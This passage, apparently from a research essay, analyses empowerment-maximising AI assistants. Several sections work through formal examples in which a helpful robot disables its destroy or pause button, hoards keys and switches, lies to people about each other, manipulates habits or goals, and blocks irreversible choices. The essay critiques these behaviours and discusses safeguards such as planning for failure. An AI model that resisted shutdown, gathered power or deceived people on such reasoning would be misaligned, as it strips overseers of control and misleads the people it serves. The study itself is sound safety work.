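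A designer could restore fixed rewards by scoring every state as if the robot would stand still from then on. The theorems would then apply to the orbit of that reward, but they would not determine what this particular assistant does. The score would also be wrong whenever the robot did something else. For example, it would still give the open corridor 3 bits just before the robot locked a door.

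Some of the mathematics carries over if the person takes the place of the agent and the robot's behaviour is fixed as part of the environment. Suppose everything the person could do from state A has a relabelled copy among what they could do from state B. Turner and colleagues prove that B then gives at least as much POWER as A for most distributions in every orbit. An assistant can use this to compare such states without knowing which goals people are likely to have, though the comparison may be wrong for a particular person.

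They also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. An assistant that maximised a far-sighted person's POWER would therefore gain almost nothing from a change the person could easily make and undo alone, and would concentrate on changes that are hard for the person to make or reverse.

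The theorems don't show whether an empowering assistant seeks power for itself, so this has to be worked out case by case. That means specifying the environment, finding the best policy for the person's options, and checking how that policy changes the robot's options. In the examples above, the robot's options increase with the tools and decrease when it gives away its keys.

### What the weights leave out

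Moving the weight from the robot's options to the person's also changes who chooses among them. A power-seeker gathers options and then decides which to use, whereas an assistant creates options for someone else to use. Much of the appeal is that the person decides what happens in the end. But the assistant has to predict that person's choices, and its help can fail if it predicts them poorly.

The game companion first treated every action available to the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to avoid the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by leaving out player actions that were likely to kill the companion, which they describe as a minimal form of trust. They think support strictly requires some coordination of this kind. The enemy in the later study also treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so it expected the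 player to walk into the lava as readily as stay on solid ground.

An assistant can also raise the measure by changing the person's beliefs instead of the world. Suppose the robot opens the left door when the person waves one hand and the right door when they wave the other, but the person doesn't know which hand means which. They have to guess, so they have a 50% chance of getting the door they want. With ζ = 2, no discount for delay and the two doors as the only goals, goal-attainment power is log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. If the robot explains the rule, goal-attainment power rises to 1 bit. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit before and after the explanation, because each wave reliably opens a different door.

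Heitzig and Potham count this as an advantage of their measure. They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that fully maximises human power does at least as well by publicly committing to a policy in advance, since a perfectly rational person can then plan around it. But a belief scores well on the measure if it increases what people can attain, whether or not it is true. They acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour when the truth would leave them able to attain less. A power-seeker that maximised only its own options would have little reason to deceive itself, though it might well deceive others.

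An agent's own options also enter its plans differently from someone else's. The robot that keeps the key to fetch a book doesn't need to measure its options, because it can judge the key by how useful it is for fetching the book. If the robot misjudges the key, it doesn't get the book or the reward.

A person's options enter a robot's plan only if a designer writes a formula to score them, and the formula has to work when the person's goal is unknown. Tarsney's result implies that even a perfectly calculated score will sometimes mislead the robot. In practice, the robot also has to estimate the score from a model of what the person can do, and it maximises the estimate whether or not the person can really do more.

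Guckelsberger and colleagues, who designed the companion, ran into this problem with injuries. In their game, a wounded character could do everything a healthy one could until its health reached zero. The companion looked only two moves ahead, so it ignored an attack on the player unless it could foresee the player's death. The designers had to change the model so that a character's actions failed more often as its health declined.

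Even random errors make an agent overestimate the value of its choice when it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an assistant compares ten actions that would each give the person 2 bits, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a bit. The action that looks best will appear to be worth 2.77 bits on average, or 3.25 bits if there are a hundred actions. Comparing more actions makes the assistant more overconfident, but the person still gets 2 bits. If the actions differ in their real effects, the assistant may choose a harmful one because its estimate is too high.

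An assistant might also create errors that raise its score. Myers and colleagues warn that this could happen when an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations. An agent that maximises its own empowerment also relies on estimates, but it can test them by acting, and it suffers many of the consequences if they are wrong. When an assistant overestimates a person's options, the person suffers the consequences. Heitzig and Potham worry that flaws in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, and they call for independent teams to try to make the whole system fail.

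## Gathering resources and resisting shutdown for the person's sake

A person can use the abilities of a robot that obeys them. If the robot reliably carries out any of m commands, and each command leads to a different outcome, the person can choose among m outcomes, which gives them up to log₂ m bits of empowerment. A robot that can do eight things on request provides 3 bits. If it acquires tools that let it do 64, it provides 6 bits, even though the person has learned nothing and owns nothing new.

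Salge and Polani describe this as the robot amplifying the person's actions. The amplification is limited because commands change the world only through what the robot does, so they can't carry more information about the outcome than the robot's own actions could. Once the robot is perfectly obedient, it can increase the empowerment the person gets from commanding it only by becoming able to do more. Its own empowerment then also rises from 3 bits to 6, because empowerment measures what the robot could do, whether or not it always obeys. An assistant that gives no weight to its own options can therefore still have a reason to collect tools, energy and access for itself.

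The incentive to gather resources is clearer for an assistant that helps by obeying than for an ordinary reward maximiser, because the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources follows from the formula. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for that step in the case of ordinary reward maximisers.

An error-prone person can have too many commands, just as they can have too many doors. The person from the earlier example, whose goal-attainment power peaks at 1.34 bits with eight options, would have 0 bits with 64. But the robot could still gain from tools that let it carry out the same eight commands more reliably.

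### Who should hold the key

An empowering assistant may also hold on to things that the person could use. Suppose every locked door in the corridor locks itself again after use, so the robot can't just open them all and step back. It can keep the key and unlock a door when the person asks, or it can hand the key over. The person gets one attempt, and a failed attempt reaches no room. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, the person's goal-attainment power is

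log₂(2 + 6r²)

where r is the chance that whoever has the key succeeds in opening the right door. The two unlocked rooms contribute 1 each, and each of the six locked rooms contributes r².

| Who uses the key | How often they fail | Person's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Never | 3 |
| Robot | 1% | 2.98 |
| Person | 5% | 2.89 |
| Robot | 10% | 2.78 |
| Person | 20% | 2.55 |

A robot that fails 10% of the time would give the key to someone who never fails, but not to someone who fails 20% of the time. As the robot becomes more reliable, it keeps control in more cases. If it fails only 1% of the time, it keeps the key even from a person who fails 5% of the time, although its help is then worth less than a tenth of a bit.

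People also get better with practice, and they can't practice without the key. Suppose someone fails 20% of the time on their first ten tries and 5% of the time after that. Compared with leaving the key with the robot that fails 10% of the time, they lose about 0.23 bits on each of the first ten tries and gain 0.11 bits on every later one. If the robot adds up bits across tries, the gains from handing over the key outweigh the losses after another 21 tries. If it discounts later tries, the gains outweigh the losses only when its discount factor is above about 0.96, so a less patient robot keeps the key forever and the person never learns.

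### Switches that only the robot can use

In their 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham describe a case in which the robot ends up with more power than the person it helps. The robot faces a row of boxes full of switches. Each switch controls a separate aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, operate switches and hand them over, but it cannot talk. It gives the person every switch they can read and then moves on to the next box, because handing over the others would take time and add nothing to what the person can do.

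Suppose each box holds ten switches, three of which people can read. After five boxes, the person has 15 switches and the robot has 35. The robot leaves its own switches alone because it doesn't know what the person would want done with them. But if each new box opens only after the robot has flipped its switches from the last one, it uses the power it holds and flips them to reach more switches for the person.

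The example relies on the robot being unable to explain the labels. A robot that could talk might find some explanations worth the delay, but it would still have no reason to share anything the person couldn't learn to use.

### Pause and destroy buttons

A robot that increases a person's options by being active also has a reason to stay active. Heitzig and Potham analyse this in their Proposition 10, where the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. They assume that:

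- There is one person, and the robot always takes the action that scores best.
- The person can attain y goals while the robot is active and only x, a smaller number, while it is paused or destroyed.
- At every step when the buttons work, the person has the robot paused with probability p and destroys it with probability q, whatever the robot has done.
- The person can undo a pause but not destruction.

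The paper concludes that the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter values. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the value of its help, y − x, is too large.

In the simulation, y is 100, x is 90 and the robot's discount rate is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working only if p is below about 1 in 11. A working button adds one goal, "have the robot paused", to the hundred others, but the person loses ten goals during each step the robot is paused, so the button is worth having only if the person seldom uses it. Destruction loses the person far more because it is permanent. If q is 1%, the robot expects to be gone for about half of its discounted future. Under the equations in the proof, when p is 1%, the robot enables the destroy button only if q is below about 0.08%.

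The robot is therefore most willing to allow a button that the person hardly ever presses, and it becomes less willing as its help becomes more valuable. With p and q both at 1%, the equations imply that the robot disables even the pause button once x falls below about 49, meaning its help more than doubles the person's goals. In the 2025 version, this threshold was about 1 for the same settings.

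The exact thresholds are doubtful for another reason. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham treated pausing the robot as one more goal. In 2026 they combine it with every other goal, which adds one bit and should double the number of goals, but their proof still adds only one goal. If a working pause button does double the number, a robot that raises the person's goals from 90 to 100 never disables that button, and it leaves the destroy button working up to a q of about 0.4%. A robot that multiplied the person's goals by ten would still disable the pause button for anyone who used it more than about 11% of the time. The general result still holds after this correction, but the robot disables the pause button in fewer cases.

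A more serious limitation is the assumption that an active robot always helps. People often press an off switch because a machine is doing something wrong, but the model contains no such case, so the robot counts every press as a loss to the person.

### The same conduct from a different motive

A robot that maximises only its own options would also keep the key and disable the destroy button. In other situations the two robots behave differently.

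| Situation | Robot that maximises its own options | Empowering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The robot uses the key better than the person | Keeps the key | Keeps the key |
| The person uses the key better than the robot | Keeps the key | Hands it over |
| The person rarely uses the pause button | Disables the button | Leaves it working |
| The person might destroy a robot that nothing can replace | Disables the destroy button | Usually disables it |
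| An equally good spare, with its own buttons, would take over | Disables the destroy button | Leaves it working |

Cannell warns in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that the two kinds of AI might look alike. This holds when the robot is more capable than the person and nothing can replace it, which is also when people would most want to tell them apart. The last row suggests a test. An assistant protects itself because x is lower than y, so it should stop resisting when people can do just as well without it, while a self-interested robot should keep resisting. The test is less useful against a robot that realises it is being tested and has a reason to appear helpful.

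### Whether it matters if people gain too

Heitzig and Potham doubt that this conduct is necessarily undesirable, because the robot refuses to let people destroy it, or gains more power than they have, only when doing so increases total human power as their formula measures it. They list protecting its own existence among the incentives that seem desirable. In their 2025 list they also wrote that the robot would "not disempower humans (by definition)", but they left this out of the 2026 list.

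Their reply is a good answer to the claim that an AI's gain must be people's loss. A person with 15 switches is better off than a person with none, even if the robot has 35. But the reply only compares what people have now with what they had before, and doesn't address what they would have left if the robot stopped helping, misjudged them or turned against them.

If the person who fails 20% of the time depends on the robot to keep the key, they have 2.78 bits while it works and 1 bit if it breaks down with the key inside it. With the key in their own hands, they would have 2.55 bits either way. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a group that forms an assembly line because specialised workers produce more. Every worker then becomes a single point of failure, so a change in one worker's behaviour can stop production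 entirely. A score that assumes the robot will keep working includes the extra production but not this risk.

The robot decides who gets the key based on its estimate of the person's skill. If it believes that someone fails 20% of the time when they actually fail 5% of the time, it keeps the key and reduces their empowerment by 0.11 bits. It also never sees them use the key, so nothing corrects its mistake. The robot does more damage when it overestimates its own skill. If it thinks it fails 10% of the time but really fails 30% of the time, the person is left with 2.30 bits, less than a clumsy person would have with their own key. Failed attempts would at least give this robot evidence of its error.

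The robot keeps its 35 switches if an attacker, a faulty update or a new owner gives it a different goal. It can then use what it gathered for the person's sake to pursue that goal, and the person's 15 switches may offer little protection. This objection applies even if the original objective was perfect and the robot's model of people was accurate.

All three concern what the robot could take away, so its own options matter to people even when its objective gives them no weight.

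### Planning for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if it might fail. In one version, the designer adds to the robot's model of the world a small chance at every step that the robot stops acting, temporarily or for good. Plans that leave people helpless without it then score worse. In a stronger version, the model also includes a small chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupt. Once corrupt, its score counts human power with a minus sign, so the robot has to plan for the possibility that its future self will work against people.

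For the person who fails 20% of the time, a robot that adds up bits at a discount rate of 0.99 hands over the key if it expects at least a 0.15% chance per step of breaking down for good. Heitzig and Potham suggest a robot failure rate above one minus its discount rate, here 1%, which is more than enough. A corrupt robot is worse than a broken one because it could also use the key to lock the two open rooms, so an even smaller chance of corruption would make the robot hand over the key.

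Li and Dennis prove a related result for teams of agents that each try to limit the others' power over them. They define a partner's power over an agent as the amount by which the agent's expected reward would fall if the partner acted against it for one step. If V is the reward when the partner behaves normally, V_bad is the reward when it turns hostile, and p is the chance that it does, then

(1 − p)V + pV_bad = V − p(V − V_bad)

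The bracket on the right is the partner's power, so planning for a small chance of betrayal amounts to subtracting a penalty for the partner's power to betray. In one of their games, a player can choose a safe move worth 2, or a move worth 3 that lets the other player reduce the payoff to 0. The safe move is better once the penalty weight is above one third.

The identity holds regardless of why the partner misbehaves, so Li and Dennis apply it to breakdowns, attacks and changed incentives. In experiments based on the cooking game Overcooked, two training methods that use this idea produced agents that gave their partners less power and avoided catastrophic losses when a partner stopped following its usual policy. One method inserted hostile actions into training, and the other added the penalty to the reward. But these agents guard against a partner, whereas an empowering assistant would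 have to limit its own power over people. Neither Heitzig nor Potham has tested whether an assistant trained this way becomes less controlling.

Planning for corruption can also give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working. Take the earlier example with y at 100 and x at 90, leave out the pause button, and suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance per step of becoming corrupt, after which the person can attain only one goal. Without a destroy button, the person can attain about 91 goals on a discounted average. With one, a person who destroys a corrupt robot at once can attain about 95, even if they also destroy a healthy robot 1% of the time. But an active robot in this model can disable its buttons, and a corrupt one would do so if the person didn't press the destroy button in time. A robot that plans for this should therefore put that button out of its own reach before it becomes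 corrupt.

Li and Dennis warn against a failure model that allows only one failure. Under such a model, a partner that has failed once can never fail again, so the agents trust it more than before and go back to their fragile assembly line. Li and Dennis solve this by applying the penalty in every state, including states reachable only through a failure. An assistant that plans for temporary breakdowns likewise needs to expect another one after each repair.

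Soft maximisation adds other failures, because the robot sometimes picks a bad action by chance. If some of the switches in the boxes could destroy the world, each new box would add to the risk that the robot flips one. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot should stop opening boxes once that risk outweighs the person's gain. A more erratic robot should stop sooner, but is also more likely to open another box by mistake. They suggest that the robot plan as if it will act more erratically than it actually does.

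The designer must still choose the failure rates. The robot keeps the key if they are too low and withholds help that people could safely have used if they are too high. The chance of corruption should also rise with the robot's power, because an attacker would rather take over a robot with 35 switches than one with none. A fixed rate instead models corruption as an accident that is equally likely whatever the robot owns.

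## Manipulation: changing the person instead of the world

A robot that keeps the key or disables a button changes what people can do. A robot that can talk could also raise its score by changing what people believe, want or usually do, without touching any door or button.

### Influence without agreement

Researchers disagree about what manipulation is, even between humans. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four elements in the existing definitions:

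- *Incentive.* Influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent.* The system behaves as if it were planning to influence them. This separates a steady pattern from a random slip, and implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
- *Covertness.* People don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm.* The influence leaves them worse off.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. They call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion when the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Harm is harder to use as a test because it requires comparing the person with how they would otherwise have turned out, and people with different politics will disagree about which changes are harmful.

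From here on, an agent *manipulates* someone if it changes their beliefs, goals or habits because this raises its own score, and does so without their understanding and agreement. This definition includes kind lies.

Informing and teaching change people too. A program that picks the order of a student's maths exercises is useless unless it changes what the student believes, but the student can know about this influence and ask for it. Influence can be manipulative even when everything said is true. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

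Measuring a person's options gives some protection against coercion. If a robot forces someone into room one by locking the other seven doors, the person's score usually falls. If the robot instead manipulates the person into choosing room one, all eight doors can stay open, so a score based on doors may not change.

### Obstacles and resources

A power-seeking AI has a motive to manipulate people because they can switch it off and because they can help it, for example by fetching things or opening doors. The robot in the corridor could guard the off switch all day, or it could falsely tell the person that the switch gives electric shocks, which takes one step and leaves the robot free to go elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues note that a system often has an incentive to change people if it can do so with little effort, and that a longer planning horizon gives it more opportunities.

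An empowering assistant can have the same motive, because it may also score better by staying on. In Heitzig and Potham's example of the pause and destroy buttons, the person has less power during a pause, so the robot would score higher if it persuaded the person to pause it less often. It might do this honestly, by explaining what the person loses, but it could also exaggerate the loss. Exaggerating would lower its score only if the false belief made other goals harder to attain.

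Any further motive depends on which measure the designer picks.

### Predictable people

Effective empowerment provides the strongest motive. It is the information that a person's real actions carry about the future, and for a single step

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s)

H(A | s) is the entropy of the person's action A in state s, which measures how hard the action is to predict. H(A | S⁺, s) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the later state S⁺ is known. This remainder can't be negative, so the information that S⁺ gives about the action can't exceed the action's entropy. Someone who takes a medicine every morning without fail scores zero for that choice, even though their life depends on it, because the action is completely predictable.

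Suppose someone wants room one nine times out of ten and otherwise wants one of seven other rooms, each equally often. With all eight doors open, they always get the room they want and score 0.75 bits. To raise the score to 3 bits by opening more doors, an assistant would need about 42 million rooms, assuming the person still wanted room one nine times out of ten and all the others equally often. The assistant could instead reach 3 bits by taking the labels off the eight doors. The person couldn't tell the rooms apart, so they would pick at random and get the room they want one time in eight.

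The assistant can't get the same result by varying the situation, because the formula compares the actions a person might take in a single state. If the assistant moved a lamp to a different room every night and the person always followed it, each choice would be predictable from the state and would still score zero. The score is above zero only when the person's actions are unpredictable within a state, either because their goals change or because they make mistakes.

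The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* suggests a partial defence. If people can always get back to where they were, and the measure covers a very long horizon, actions carry information only by revealing a goal, so the assistant gains nothing by confusing someone. It could still gain by making the person's goals less predictable. If actions have permanent results, as in rooms that nobody can leave, the assistant does gain by confusing people. The paper's experiments were unlikely to show this, because the assistants moved blocks or carried food and could not argue with their simulated partners.

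### Options a person doesn't know about

Ordinary empowerment doesn't depend on how the person behaves, so an assistant gains nothing by changing their habits or goals. A person with eight open doors has 3 bits of empowerment whether they use all of them or only one.

But the score is also 3 bits if the person has never heard of rooms three to eight, or wrongly believes that those doors set off an alarm. An assistant that maximises empowerment gains nothing by correcting the person, and it has a reason to lie if lying would save it a step in opening another door. Heitzig and Potham add that such a robot would not ask people to confirm their orders, because the formula does not account for orders given by mistake.

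This measure can also reward deception, depending on where the designer measures the outcome. Salge and Polani measure a person's empowerment at that person's own senses. A headset that showed a different scene for each of 64 button presses would give the person 6 bits, twice the 3 bits they would get from a choice of eight real rooms, even if they never left the corridor. Measuring outcomes in the world instead would remove this incentive.

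### Equal weight for every goal

Suppose room five is jammed shut, the other seven rooms are open, and the person wants room five. An assistant that maximised satisfaction could persuade them to want room six. Doing so would not raise POWER or goal-attainment power, because the designer fixed the goals and their weights in advance. POWER is 7/8 and goal-attainment power is 2.81 bits whichever room the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a general technique in which a system plans as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state. A fixed list of goals likewise makes the assistant plan as if it could not change what the person wants.

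However, the list does not protect the goals a person already has. Suppose a course teaches someone to open two extra rooms but also destroys their interest in music. Goal-attainment power rises from 3 bits to 3.32, and POWER from 0.89 to 0.91. Neither score reflects the lost interest, and any musical goal on the list still counts as attainable.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot learns what a person probably wants and weights the goals accordingly. This would bring back the robot's motive to change the person's goals. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that the person wants the jammed room, the weighted sum is ½ and the score is −1 bit. If it then persuades them to want an open room, the score rises to 0, even though the robot hasn't opened any doors.

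Goal-attainment power can also reward changes to a person's habits. In an example behaviour model, Heitzig and Potham let people act out of habit some of the time and deliberate the rest, with a level of rationality that may depend on the state. They note that the robot would then favour states in which people are more rational, which could be a good reason to teach them or let them rest. The incentive to change habits is more troublesome. Suppose habit takes someone to room one half the time, whatever their goal, and they otherwise choose perfectly. They can reach room one with certainty and each of the other seven rooms with probability ½. With ζ = 2, their score is log₂(1 + 7 × ¼), or 1.46 bits. Breaking the habit would raise it to 3 bits, even if they nearly always want to be in room one.

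If the robot's model treats the routine as one of the person's goals, the robot gains nothing by breaking it. But someone who never works on Sundays may consider that a goal, while the model might represent it as a habit that gets in the way of their goals. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, and that an AI system may not separate them the way humans do.

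### Useful lies about other people

A more direct motive to deceive appears when several people affect one another. Heitzig and Potham think their robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour when most equilibria are bad for everyone and the best outcomes are far from any equilibrium. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't analyse it formally.

For example, two neighbours share a rack of keys, and each wants to be able to open as many rooms as possible. The table shows how many rooms each could open.

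| | Second neighbour leaves the rack alone | Second neighbour takes extra keys |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour leaves the rack alone | 8 each | First 2, second 10 |
| First neighbour takes extra keys | First 10, second 2 | 4 each |

Each neighbour does better by taking keys, whatever the other does. If they understand each other correctly, both take keys and end up with four rooms each, or 2 bits. The robot can do better by falsely telling each of them that the other would find out and take keys in return. Each then expects four rooms from taking keys and eight from leaving the rack alone, so both leave it alone and get 3 bits. Since nobody takes keys, nobody discovers that the threat was false.

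Sometimes such a lie comes true. Suppose a heavy door opens only when two people push together, and each expects the other not to bother. If the robot tells each of them that the other is about to push, both will push.

Heitzig and Potham defend this conduct in the same way as the robot's refusal to be destroyed, by arguing that it happens only when human power rises. But each neighbour now wrongly thinks the other is vindictive, and neither agreed to that. The score includes this harm only if the robot's model predicts that this false belief will make some other goal harder to attain.

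They suggest a penalty on the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. Suppose each neighbour now thinks retaliation is 90% likely, while the robot's model puts it at 10%. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the difference is 2.54 bits per neighbour, and the lie gains each of them 1 bit. A robot that simply added up bits would not lie if the penalty's weight were above about 0.4.

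The penalty applies to beliefs rather than statements, so it also discourages misleading people with true stories. But it compares those beliefs with the robot's model instead of the facts. If the neighbours would retaliate but the model predicts that they won't, the robot has a reason to talk people out of a correct belief. The penalty also covers only beliefs about what people will do, so the robot could still lie that the off switch gives electric shocks.

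The robot could help the neighbours honestly if it could make the threat real, for instance by binding itself to lock the rack against anyone who takes extra keys.

### Binding commitments

In their Proposition 9, Heitzig and Potham show why their robot would bind itself in this way, though only for a case with one person. They assume that:

- The robot can commit irrevocably to any policy that fixes one action for every state, and it always chooses what scores best.
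- The person plans perfectly for what they expect the robot to do, and expects nothing that the robot has ruled out.
- None of the person's goals depends on whether the robot commits.

In the proof, a robot commits to the policy it would have followed anyway. Its behavior doesn't change, so every plan the person could have followed works as well as before. But the person now knows what the robot will do, instead of having to guess, and can choose the plan that works best with that policy. No goal becomes harder to reach, and some usually become easier.

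According to the proposition, this policy is also the best one to commit to, but that doesn't follow. Suppose the person must wait at one of two gates and the robot opens one of them. The left gate works 60% of the time and the right gate always works, but the person expects the robot to open the left one and waits there. Without a commitment, the robot does best to open the left gate. Committing to that gate leaves the chance of success at 60%, but if the robot commits to the right gate, the person will wait there instead and success is certain. With ζ = 2, that adds 1.47 bits if all the person's goals lie beyond the gates. The robot therefore has an even stronger reason to make commitments than the proposition implies.

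A binding commitment can't mislead anyone about the conduct it covers, because the robot has to do what it announced. This gives the robot a reason to be open about its own plans, but not to be truthful about other people or the world. The assumption of perfect planning also excludes people who would do better if they were lied to. Suppose a gate closes at 12:30. Someone who tends to dawdle has a 70% chance of arriving before it closes if they know this, but a 95% chance if the robot tells them it closes at noon. The lie adds 0.88 bits to their goal-attainment power.

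A robot can't explain every detail of a complicated policy, so it has to choose what to disclose. Heitzig and Potham propose giving the robot a few buttons, each labelled with one of its policies. The person would press a button to bind the robot to that policy. To choose the policies, the robot divides the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and finds the best policy for each group. It then moves each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

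A robot that maximises a person's ordinary empowerment has no reason to make commitments, because its score doesn't depend on what the person believes. A power-seeker has a reason to avoid them, because binding itself to one policy would leave it with a single possible action in every state and reduce its own empowerment to zero. It might still give up a few actions in exchange for others, for example by promising not to enter a room if people agree not to switch it off.

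### What approval teaches

Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude learn partly from human approval, not from any measure of people's options. Carroll and colleagues warned that learning from approval gives a system an incentive to win it by any means, including manipulation. For example, raters may approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, meaning that someone's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Someone can be disempowered in this sense without losing any options.

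A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation, from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

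| Distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

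These figures are approximate. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus's rating matched a human's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The last column probably understates the problem, since people may act on bad advice and never come back to say so.

Most of these cases are not manipulation in the sense used here. Anthropic says users are "not being passively manipulated", because they ask what to do or whether they are right, and Claude obliges. False beliefs came mostly from Claude flattering users by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom from invention. In severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and some regretted it immediately.

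Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Their ratings fell below average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it, presumably because they still believed it. Approval is therefore a poor safeguard against successful deception. This evidence is limited because users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

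Besides users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, developers often use a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the assistant's answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. For each conversation, they generated 32 answers and selected those that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers, even though developers had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

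The study can't show how an assistant trained on an options measure would behave, but the measures would score these cases differently. Someone who sends every suggested script unchanged is easy to predict, so their effective empowerment is close to zero. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to stop writing scripts, much as Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant stops when the programmer has a decision to make. Ordinary empowerment would not fall, because the person could always have written something else. Goal-attainment power might rise if the scripts worked. Someone who suddenly breaks with their family over an imagined conspiracy could have high effective empowerment, because the act is hard to predict and changes a lot.

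## Keeping options open against the person's wishes

An assistant can tell a person the truth and keep all their options open, yet still stop them from getting what they want. Committing to one option usually means giving up others, so an assistant rewarded for keeping a person's options open loses reward whenever the person makes an irreversible decision.

### Why waiting outscores choosing

Suppose all eight rooms in the corridor are unlocked and nobody who enters a room can leave it. At every step the person walks up to a door and goes in, unless the robot stands in the way. Each step that starts in the corridor is worth 3 bits, because the person has eight rooms to choose from. Each step in a room is worth 0, because nothing the person does there makes any difference. The robot adds up these scores at a discount rate of 0.9, just as *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*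 adds up effective empowerment over time. If the person spends n steps in the corridor, the total is

3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 30 × (1 − 0.9^n)

The robot scores 3 bits if the person chooses at once, 19.5 if they choose on the tenth step, and 30 if they never choose, so it scores highest by blocking the doors forever.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that maximises its own empowerment when someone reaches for the off switch. If it can do eight different things at each step while it is on, it scores 3 bits by going off after one step and 30 by staying on forever. Being off and being in a room are both absorbing states. If a step outside the absorbing state is worth o and a step inside it is worth z, staying out forever beats entering at once by

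(o − z) × γ/(1 − γ)

This is positive whenever o is greater than z, and it grows as the agent looks further ahead.

The assistant's reason to prevent commitment is stronger than an ordinary agent's reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to most reward functions but not to all of them. For example, a robot gains nothing by avoiding shutdown if its reward is highest when it is off. Measures of options have no such exception here, because a room that nobody can leave always offers less choice than the corridor.

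The 30-bit figure depends on a flaw in the scoring, because the corridor is scored as if the robot were about to stand still and let the person through. Effective empowerment and goal-attainment power use the robot's real behaviour, so they don't reward blocking the doors forever, but they still reward delay. In the table, the person keeps trying the same door, all eight rooms are equally likely to be the one they want, and goal-attainment power uses ζ = 2 with γ_h = 0.99.

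| Measure, added up at a discount rate of 0.9 | Score if the person chooses at once | Robot's best plan | Score of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, as if the robot will stand still | 3 | Never let the person in | 30 |
| POWER, as if the robot will stand still | 5.4 | Never let the person in | 8.9 |
| Effective empowerment | 3 | Let them in on the tenth try | 11.6 |
| Goal-attainment power | 3.0 | Let them in on the 23rd try | 23.0 |

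POWER favours delay less strongly because a room still scores ½, the average of the rewards it might hold. But the score is still ½ when the person has just picked that room as their favourite.

Heitzig and Potham write that a robot using a discounted version of channel capacity, like the one Myers and colleagues use, would obey an order right away. That is correct for a single step's score, which is highest when the person's action takes effect soonest. But when the scores of many steps are added up, delaying gives a higher total, because every step of delay adds another score.

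### A child, a landing and a wish to die

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment is that someone's goal may limit their capacity to pursue other goals. Their example is a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

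A designer could answer that parenthood also opens up options, and add those to the count. The result would then depend on how finely the designer divides family life compared with travel. To get the answer right for a particular couple, the assistant would need to know how much they want a child, which a goal-agnostic assistant does not try to learn.

Du and colleagues' landing copilot showed the same conflict in practice. When its bonus for the player's options was too large, it kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air has more options open than one that has landed.

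A commenter on Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagines deciding to stop living after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. An AI that maximised the commenter's empowerment would resist that decision. It would also resist smaller losses of empowerment, since anything below the maximum scores worse. The commenter argues that if people have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get what they validly want, its designers still face the problem of making it accept correction.

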